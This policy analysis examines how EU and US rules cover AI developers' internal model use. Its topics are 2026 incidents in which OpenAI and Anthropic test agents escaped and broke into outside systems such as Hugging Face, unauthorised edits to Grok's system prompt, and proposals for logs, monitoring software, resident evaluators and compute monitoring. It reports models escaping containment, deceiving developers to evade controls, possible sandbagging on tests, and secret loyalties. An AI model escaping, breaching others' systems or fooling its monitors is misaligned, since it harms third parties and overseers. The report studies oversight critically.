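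On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation. Both had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company that ignores a formal request, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, can be fined for that alone. If the answers are still inadequate, the office can examine a model directly and ask for its source code.

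Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission had wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

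Bloomberg's sources also described a possible legal argument that the incidents were a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument seems more promising than claiming that an escape puts an agent into service. The Commission could treat the breaches as evidence of how carefully each company manages the risks of the models it sells. It would still have to explain why Article 2(8) doesn't protect the research in which the failure happened.

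The companies could inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing to its preliminary findings before any fine, under rules that took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). A company that disputed the act's scope could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which might give the first authoritative ruling on that scope.

### Other checks on testing

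Laws against hacking contain no exemption for AI research. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Hacking laws often require proof that someone meant to break in, which is hard to show when no human directed the agent.

Product liability law raises a similar problem. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that under EU rules a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether that argument should be enough for an AI company, or whether authorities should look at what the company did to prevent the escape.

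Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved and published their own report on 26 August. Anthropic was discussing a similar review with METR that would include all of Anthropic's transcripts. Such reviews can test a company's account of an incident, but they depend on the company's cooperation and happen after the damage is done.

### Why the law exempts research

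According to Recital 25 of the AI Act, the exemption is meant to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. A university team shouldn't have to meet the standards for a commercial product every time it tries an idea. Many experiments fail, and developers may not know what a model can do until they test it.

The exemption also protects safety work. Researchers who study deception may need to build a deceptive model, and a company that wants to know how well its model can hack has to let it try. If every such test were subject to product rules and possible fines, companies might run fewer tests or move them out of the EU. With fewer tests, they would know less about a model when they released it.

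Regulators could not keep up either if a rule treated every test run like a product launch. Anthropic's review covered nearly 4,000 runs for each of the AI Office's 36 staff, and only six of the runs had led to a breach. The rule would produce a huge amount of paperwork about tests without a breach.

Heavy penalties could also discourage candour. Both companies published detailed accounts, and Anthropic's covered breaches that nobody outside the company had noticed. The next company might search its records less thoroughly if the results could lead to a fine. This concern applies less to OpenAI, which published its account after Hugging Face had already announced the breach.

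These are good reasons to keep most research out of the act, but they don't justify the whole exemption. Freedom of science lets researchers decide what to study, but it doesn't require bystanders to accept the risks of an experiment without any rules on containment. EU law on genetically modified microbes, for example, applies to research laboratories, which must assess the risks, keep the organisms contained and report accidents. The Commission's comparison with an escaped virus therefore also shows that the AI Act lacks similar rules for the research it exempts.

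Küsters makes a similar comparison with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents from pre-release tests, through the Code of Practice, official guidance or a separate mechanism. Such a reporting duty would apply to a handful of failures and not to ordinary experiments. Anthropic would have had to report its three breaches only after it found them in July, so the duty would work better alongside a requirement to monitor the most dangerous tests while they run.

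## What US law sees of AI developers' internal use of their own models

California's and New York's AI safety laws explicitly mention developers' internal use of their own models. Both require the biggest developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. Neither state checks those summaries against the underlying evidence, and Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The EU's AI Act covers internal use only through definitions that lawyers still dispute.

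### How staff use differs from customer use

Customers reach a model through an app or an API, which limits what they can do and usually keeps a log. Employees may use the same model with fewer limits. Kwon and Casper describe developers doing internal research with "helpful-only" versions, which are trained to comply with any request. Unlike an outside chatbot, a model inside the company may also be able to read private code, change some of it, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems.

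There are good reasons for some of this. The company knows who its employees are and controls the computers they use, and a researcher studying misuse needs a model that doesn't refuse. But the NSA had also vetted its administrators, and one of them, Edward Snowden, still leaked classified documents.

Releasing a model to customers also exposes it to outside scrutiny. When a public model misbehaves, users post screenshots, researchers run tests and journalists call the company. Internal use gets none of this scrutiny. Employees may notice a fault, but they usually owe the company confidentiality and often own shares in it.

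Faults in internal models can reach the public later. If a model helps write the training code for its successor, a mistake that nobody catches may end up in a product.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show what one insider can do. The company's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on the social network X. Like other chatbots, Grok receives standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. Anyone who can edit that prompt can change the answers millions of people get, without retraining the model.

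In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early that morning and bypassed its review process.

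xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The second promise resembles the NSA's two-person rule. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but they can't confirm that the published text is the one running on xAI's servers. They also had only the company's word for who was responsible in each case.

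Users caught both changes quickly because Grok was a public product. If an employee had altered a model that only xAI's engineers used, for example to review code, nobody outside the company would have seen the results.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper's paper, written in January 2026, identifies three gaps in how US and European rules treat internal deployment.

The clearest case of unclear scope is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a federal bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would make developers of advanced AI take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and ban them from deploying a model unless they comply. But the bill defines deploying as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would give the department no leverage over a model that never leaves the company.

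Assessments done at a single point in time leave another gap. A regulator can ask for a test of each product version a company releases, but the company can retrain an internal model or give it new tools every day. EU rules and the state laws partly address this by requiring a new assessment or disclosure after a significant change, but the developer largely decides which changes are significant.

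If a company compares each version of its model only with the one before, small changes can add up without triggering a new assessment. Suppose it updates the model every week, each update makes the model 3% better at some dangerous task, and the company reassesses only after an improvement of at least 10%. After 13 weeks the model is 1.03¹³, or about 1.47, times as good as at the start, and the company has never had to reassess it. Comparing each version with the last one assessed would trigger a new assessment in the fourth week.

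The remaining gap is that regulators don't know what to ask for. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand code, training data and model weights, but only from a company it knew the bill covered. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could run a powerful internal model for years, in breach of its duty to take part, and the department might learn of it only if a whistleblower came forward or the company eventually released the model. They contrast this with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which submit their plans before testing a drug on people.

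This last gap is probably wider for models than for companies. Few companies can afford to train the most powerful models, and regulators could list most of those companies from news reports. But they can't learn from the news which models each company uses internally, what those models can do, or what access they have.

### California, New York and the federal evaluation bill

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced most of the original text with provisions close to California's.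 It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still showed that date in November. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced and has not moved since, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal evaluation bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In committee |
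| What triggers the duties | Internal use, with a review before "extensive" use | The same | A request from the Energy Department, or release |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state accepts | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | None |
| Registration | None | Every two years | None |
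| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | None |
| Maximum or minimum penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | At least $1 million a day |

Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duties on internal use apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is an odd proxy for the risk of internal use, because a developer with rich investors and no products could train a powerful model, use it only internally and stay below the threshold.

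The risks in question are also extreme. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Grok incidents would have fallen far short of this definition.

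Both states exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. New York exempts universities only for academic research, but it exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium, without that limit. The broader exemption may make little difference in practice if the consortium never trains a model large enough for the law to cover.

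Under both laws, a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. But the summaries, which go to California's Office of Emergency Services or to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, are exempt from public records requests. Neither law requires the developer to send the test results behind a summary.

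Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both laws penalize materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers some reason to be accurate. But a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered, and a company with little chance of being caught could treat it as a business expense.

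New York's registration rule requires developers to identify their owners, offices and contacts. Developers don't have to list their models, so registration mainly gives regulators the information they could most easily have found themselves.

### When internal use becomes "extensive"

Both state laws require a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively".

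Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and its staff gradually come to rely on it:

| Month | How staff use the model |
|---|---|
| January | Five researchers try it on old software bugs and throw away its answers |
| February | Fifty engineers use it to draft code, which colleagues check |
| March | Six hundred engineers use it every day, and it writes most of the company's new code |
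| April | It starts training runs overnight without anyone approving each one |

The company never holds a meeting to decide whether to deploy the model. If use counts as extensive once the company keeps the model's work, the review was due in February. Under a test based on the number of users, it might have been due in March, and under one based on the model's capabilities, in April. The company could also call the whole period an experiment, because its engineers are still finding faults and improving the model.

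The difference between February and April matters because a review is most useful before a model gets access to important systems. By April, engineers may have organised their work around the model, and withdrawing it would disrupt that work.

Some duties apply despite the ambiguity. The framework must cover risks from any internal use, and the requirement to send summaries doesn't contain the word "extensively". But a developer has to summarise only "any assessment" it has made. If its framework lets it delay an assessment until use becomes extensive, there may be nothing about the model to summarise before then.

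A developer could define "extensively" in its own framework, and the state could then hold it to that definition. The public would at least know how the company interprets the word. New York could also define it, since the RAISE Act lets its new office make rules to implement the law. SB 53 includes no similar general power. It requires the state to review some of its definitions every year, such as "frontier model", but not "extensively".

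### What counts as an incident

The definition of an incident probably matters more than whether a developer has 15 days or 72 hours to report one. In both states, a developer has to report that it lost control of a model only if somebody died or suffered bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, certain thefts of model weights that lead to injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

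Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and nothing suggests the damage reached a billion dollars. SB 53's deception category excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, and otherwise applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore make a good argument that SB 53, which sets a 15-day reporting deadline, did not require it to report the breach at all.

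New York's deadline is shorter than California's and harder to put off. The 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it can't delay the report by keeping an internal investigation open. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when that was. If death or serious injury is imminent, a developer in either state must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

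### Employees who report a danger

The states can't easily check the summaries they receive, so employees are an important safeguard. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection applies even if no law has been broken. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

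If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. This demanding standard should help employees whose managers start to criticize their performance only after they report.

SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover an engineer who uses the model all day but has no responsibility for safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation. SB 53 protects employees, so a contractor in Edward Snowden's position might not qualify either. New York also has a general whistleblower law, but the RAISE Act adds no further protection.

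### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and several proposals would do so. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order did not overturn any state law, which would take a court or Congress.

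In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden for three years state laws on developing AI models. Roll Call (2026) reported that an accompanying document described the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as "federalized" under the draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

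The FRONTIER Act would require more of developers on internal use than either state's law does. A large developer's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and the bill doesn't limit this to models used "extensively". The Commerce Department would receive summaries every three months, or on another schedule it accepts, and incident reports within 72 hours. Any loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control". In a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, cited that month's escape from a test as something that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

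Outside auditors would also examine internal use at the largest developers. Developers could pay up to $1 million for each day of a violation, including each day a summary is late. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's internal use of a model, a power that neither state law provides.

In exchange, the states would lose their own rules on reporting, auditing and transparency for catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although it describes a ban on "new" state obligations, which could be read as sparing laws already in force. If pre-emption began as soon as the bill became law, developers could be free of the state frameworks for up to a year before the federal ones were due.

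The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, points out that an earlier proposal had a whole title on whistleblowers, and that the FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report an incident but doesn't protect employees who do. California's protections might survive, because they concern employment rather than reporting or audits. But they exist partly to let staff report breaches of SB 53, and staff would have less to report if federal law replaced that law's main duties.

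The Senate was working on its own version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Until Congress passes one of these bills, SB 53 remains in force, and New York's law is due to start in January.

### Federal testing before release

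Separately, in early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that IAPP's *A view from DC* called a pivot towards overseeing powerful models, at least where national security is concerned. His administration planned to have a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models before companies release them to the public.

Testing a model before release could catch dangerous abilities before customers get them, but the company's own engineers may have relied on the model for months by then. If the company never plans to release the model, the tests have no deadline. OpenAI described the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach as a prototype it did not plan to release.

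The research institute Data & Society objects in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* that the plan relies on a single laboratory check. The institute wants oversight throughout development and use, and notes that CAISI itself has called monitoring after release crucial. It also criticises a proposed working group that reportedly included only government and industry. Such a group would give the companies being tested a large say in the tests.

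### What developers disclose by choice

Developers talk about how they use their own AI, often to show how good it is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI wrote roughly 90% of the company's code and that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman of OpenAI set a goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Elon Musk has written that Grok would read every post on X, more than 100 million a day, to choose what users see.

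These remarks are useful evidence that internal models do important work, but they don't describe the risks. A figure of 90% could include code that engineers rewrote or threw away. It also leaves out whether the model can change live systems, how often it breaks rules and who checks its work. The state bans on false statements wouldn't help much, because they cover claims about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework, not claims about productivity.

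System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, are a more natural place for such details. Under SB 53, a system card can also serve as the transparency report that a developer must publish when it releases a frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of any outside evaluators. It doesn't have to describe how staff used the model before release, what access they gave it or whether they used a helpful-only version. Developers don't have to publish a report for a model that they use only internally.

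More has sometimes become public after an incident. For example, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach revealed how the company monitored its staff's coding agents. But for ordinary staff use, when nothing has visibly gone wrong, neither state law gives outsiders access to the logs they would need to check a developer's account.

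## Proposals to monitor AI developers and their staff

Researchers, lawmakers and some of the companies have proposed ways for outsiders to check how AI developers use their own models. The breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 and the unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 offer a rough test of each proposal, based on whether it would have revealed these problems sooner.

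### Regular reports on internal models

California and New York require summaries of risk from internal use but don't specify which facts the summaries should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list. It covers models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or generating training data. This includes models that customers can also use.

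| Category | What the developer would report | Main worry about reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills; how internal models differ from public ones; their share of the company's internal computing | Rivals could learn the company's strategy and speed up their own work |
| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they work without human steering; how much of their work experts review | Rivals could copy its methods |
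| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; attempts to fool them; results of tests for misbehaviour | Attackers could learn where the gaps are |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff raise concerns; how the company reviews its rules | Companies might avoid looking for problems they would have to report |

Developers would report after any significant change in how they use internal models, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a short version of each report, while regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details.

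Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions for companies that find the whole list too much. One is what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answer would help readers interpret claims like Amodei's statement that AI wrote roughly 90% of Anthropic's code.

Some developers already publish some of this information. Anthropic has disclosed that it tested its Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before wide internal use, and that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from it. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models, but did not estimate the cost.

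These reports probably wouldn't have revealed the 2026 breaches, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A model taking a hacking test also isn't clearly doing a privileged task, so the reports might not have covered the tests. The question about safeguards could have helped, because if OpenAI had needed to list which internal activities its monitoring software covered, somebody might have noticed that hacking tests were missing.

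A quarterly report would also have been far too slow for the Grok incidents. But after the first incident, in February 2025, asking who could edit Grok's instructions might have exposed the weak controls before the second incident in May.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a false statement would stay on record. That seems optimistic, since people can recognize the statement as false only if they learn the truth some other way.

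### Logs of what staff do

A log of how employees use internal models would be one source of independent evidence. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep auditable records of test results, incidents and changes to their systems. A fuller log would also show who gave a model which instructions and what access the model had. Software would flag suspicious entries for someone outside the team, such as a security officer or an external auditor.

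This proposal fits the Grok case best. An automatic alert to another team whenever anyone edited Grok's instructions could have exposed both changes within minutes and identified who made them. As at the NSA, the log would have to be inaccessible to the people it covers.

Anthropic's breaches show that keeping records isn't enough. The company already had the records of its tests when it went looking for breaches in July. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six that led to breaches (1 − 0.99⁶). Reading 10% would have raised the chance to 47%, but that would have meant going through 14,000 runs. Software therefore has to check every run, and people can read the ones it flags. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring software would have given early warning of the Hugging Face breach suggests this can work.

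The monitoring software needs testing too. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Employees may reasonably object to having their conversations with a model logged, since they might ask it about an illness or for help with a complaint about their manager. A company could log only work systems, hide names until an entry raises a serious concern, and record each time a reviewer opens an entry. Anthropic already restricts and records its reviewers' access to customers' chats, so it could presumably do the same for its staff's chats.

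Logging could also slow safety research. A researcher trying to make a model deceive people would repeatedly set off alarms. Registering the experiment in advance would let reviewers know what to expect and would take much less time than getting approval for every run.

### Safeguards against a company's own leaders

Logs of how a model is used are little help if the person misusing it is the boss of whoever reviews them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine an extreme version of this problem, in which company leaders, heads of state or military officials use AI to seize power. The paper focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking.

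The research organisation Forethought summarises its report in *AI-enabled coups*, which gives three risk factors. Leaders could use AI systems loyal only to them to replace staff who might refuse an order. Someone could train a model to have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models from helping with coups and to have several independent groups test whether the models obey. Developers would also audit models for secret loyalties, guard against unauthorised use of models that lack safety restrictions, and tell outsiders how they are using their computing power and what their models can do. They also recommend giving several independent groups access to advanced capabilities, so that no small group monopolises them.

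The February change to Grok, whoever was responsible for it, was a small example of an AI system favouring its company's owner. The instruction was in plain English, so an outsider with access to the live instructions could have found it by reading them, but an audit of the trained model alone would have missed it. If the bias had come from training instead, there would have been no written instruction to find, and auditors would have had to compare many answers about Musk with answers about other people.

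These safeguards would have done little about the 2026 breaches, because no person ordered those breaches. Giving more groups access to advanced capabilities also gives thieves more places to steal them from. But most of the other measures would also help against ordinary misuse by executives, so they can be worthwhile even if a coup is very unlikely.

### Auditors and resident inspectors

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

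The accord had no deadlines until December. The signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. They also aim to convene an independent board committee by then. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

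Anthropic has gone further by bringing evaluators into its offices. In October it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. They are there at the company's invitation, but they work on site like the government inspectors at American nuclear plants.

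On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

METR's early work at Anthropic suggests what outsiders can add. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator with only Anthropic's summary could not have known that informed outsiders disagreed about the threshold.

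Resident inspectors might have exposed OpenAI's problem sooner. An inspector who heard about the agent that reached the internet in late May could have asked what would prevent another such incident. At Anthropic, six people could not have read every test run, but they might have asked whether anyone had checked that the tests were isolated from the internet. At xAI, an auditor could have confirmed that Grok was using the published instructions, but without an automatic alert, users would probably still have spotted the changes first.

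**Trade secrets.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help criminals or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators instead of publishing it. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle secrets similarly.

The public has to trust evaluators when it can't see their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is much better than undisclosed redactions, but readers still can't judge the missing evidence.

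**Capture.** Inspectors can become too close to the people they inspect, especially if those people pay them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may be reluctant to publish findings that would deter them.

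METR has other funding, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to be in the building. A law guaranteeing access would remove that pressure, though government inspectors might go easy on a company they hoped to work for later. Regulators could rotate inspectors, make them wait before taking such jobs, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

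Evaluators who hold several companies' secrets are an attractive target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Having evaluators work only on the developer's machines would reduce this risk. Those machines need protecting anyway, but Kwon and Casper warn that competition discourages companies from taking the time to secure them properly.

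### Wider protection for whistleblowers

Kwon and Casper argue that employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations inside a company. California's new protections mainly cover staff who handle serious safety risks. A wider law could protect any employee or contractor who reports a danger to a regulator or resident inspector. That would include engineers who use a model all day and may notice faults before the safety team does.

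Such a law might have helped at OpenAI, where staff had seen warning signs, but only if they had recognised how serious the signs were. At Anthropic, nobody knew about the breaches until July. At xAI, a colleague who saw the new instructions could have raised the alarm, but an automatic alert would have been faster and would not have put anyone's job at risk.

Wider protection for employees who complain costs little to run, but it will bring some mistaken complaints and could expose trade secrets. Requiring employees to take complaints to officials bound by confidentiality would limit leaks. Companies would also need to stop managers from searching staff logs to find out who had complained.

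### When monitoring should start, and penalties

Any compulsory version of these proposals has to specify which models it covers. In one of the two approaches Kwon and Casper describe, a rule could apply when a model does important work, has access to sensitive systems or runs with fewer safeguards. These conditions are good indicators of risk, but regulators would rely on the company to admit it had met them.

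A rule could instead apply once staff had used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. Such a threshold is easier to check and harder to evade, but it can miss the most worrying uses. Five researchers asking a model about dangerous viruses might use far less computing power than a marketing department summarising its emails.

Regulators could also require a new assessment when a model passes a test for a dangerous ability, gets a sensitive new task or is involved in repeated incidents. This would help with models that change between scheduled reviews. However, a company might train its models to do badly on the test, and regulators would have to keep updating the conditions that trigger an assessment.

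Kwon and Casper suggest penalties such as fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company fixes its internal practices, or personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent those practices. The release ban would hurt a company that depends on sales but not one that keeps its best model to itself. Personal liability could reach executives at both. All of these penalties depend on someone discovering the violation, so they would also require logs, inspectors or whistleblowers.

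Anthropic's chief executive has called for legislation that includes some of these ideas. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, and limits on how quickly AI can improve itself. He also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Anthropic would find it easier than most rivals to comply with a rule on resident evaluators, because it already has some. Lawmakers therefore have reason to get advice on the details from people outside the industry, though Anthropic's advantage doesn't make the rule a bad one.

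### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In the same essay, Amodei announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful). The wait gives staff time to look for faults before the company uses the model to help build its successor.

The two-week wait for a new model restrains Anthropic only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous one. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose about 2.8 days of progress at the old pace. If it would double their speed, they lose 14 days. The wait therefore slows the company most when the new model is a big improvement, which is probably when caution is most useful.

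Outsiders can't verify the wait from public information because they would need to know when the 14 days began and what staff did with the model during them. METR's team could check this if Anthropic let it see the usage logs, but some cases would still be borderline. An engineer who uses the new model to fix a fault in the training software might be doing routine maintenance or capabilities research. Anthropic could publish its definition of capabilities research and ask METR to confirm after each release that staff had followed it.

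The wait would not have revealed any of the breaches sooner. They happened during tests of hacking ability, which is the kind of work a company might do in those two weeks. A company that used the time for more hacking tests, without better containment and monitoring, could make another escape more likely. The wait does not apply to the changes to Grok, which was already on sale.

### Monitoring computing power

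Governments could also look for powerful AI by monitoring the computers used to train it. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal's AI provisions (Lu, *Compute Monitoring*, 2025).

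Monitoring through cloud companies could reveal a developer that regulators hadn't heard of. But small companies can end up being monitored more closely than the largest ones. Google, for example, rents out computing power and also trains its own models. The draft rule would have required it to report a foreign start-up's training run but not its own. A developer with its own data centres wouldn't have a cloud company to report it.

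A developer could also try to stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a training run among cloud companies. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, three companies could each do a third of a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶, and none of them would have to report it. Training would probably be slower, because the three parts would have to exchange data.

Cloud companies could learn more by looking at what their customers are training, but Lu argues that the US Constitution limits the government's power to make them do this. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but courts have generally held that it doesn't protect routine business records, such as the phone numbers a customer dials, because the customer has given that information to the company. The same reasoning probably lets the government collect records of how much computing power someone bought.

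Lu thinks the Fourth Amendment would probably protect encrypted training data, because the customer has deliberately kept it private, sometimes even from the cloud company. Courts disagree about whether customers give up that protection by accepting a company's terms of service.

The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say. A requirement to report the date and size of a training run would probably survive a court challenge, since those are plain facts that cloud companies already record. Requiring a cloud company to judge whether a model could be used for cyberattacks is legally riskier, because the answer is partly an opinion.

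Lu argues that forcing companies to build a way around their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, because courts have treated some computer code as speech. This is the least certain part of her argument, because other legal scholars think purely functional code shouldn't count as speech, and no court settled the question when the FBI tried to make Apple unlock an iPhone in 2016.

The information easiest to collect lawfully is the least revealing. Lu suggests that future chips could report how much computing a customer had done, and where, without exposing the data. Even perfect records of this kind would not have revealed the 2026 breaches, because they would show how much computing a test used but not whether an agent had broken into another company. They would not have revealed the changes to Grok either, since editing a few lines of instructions takes almost no computing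 power.

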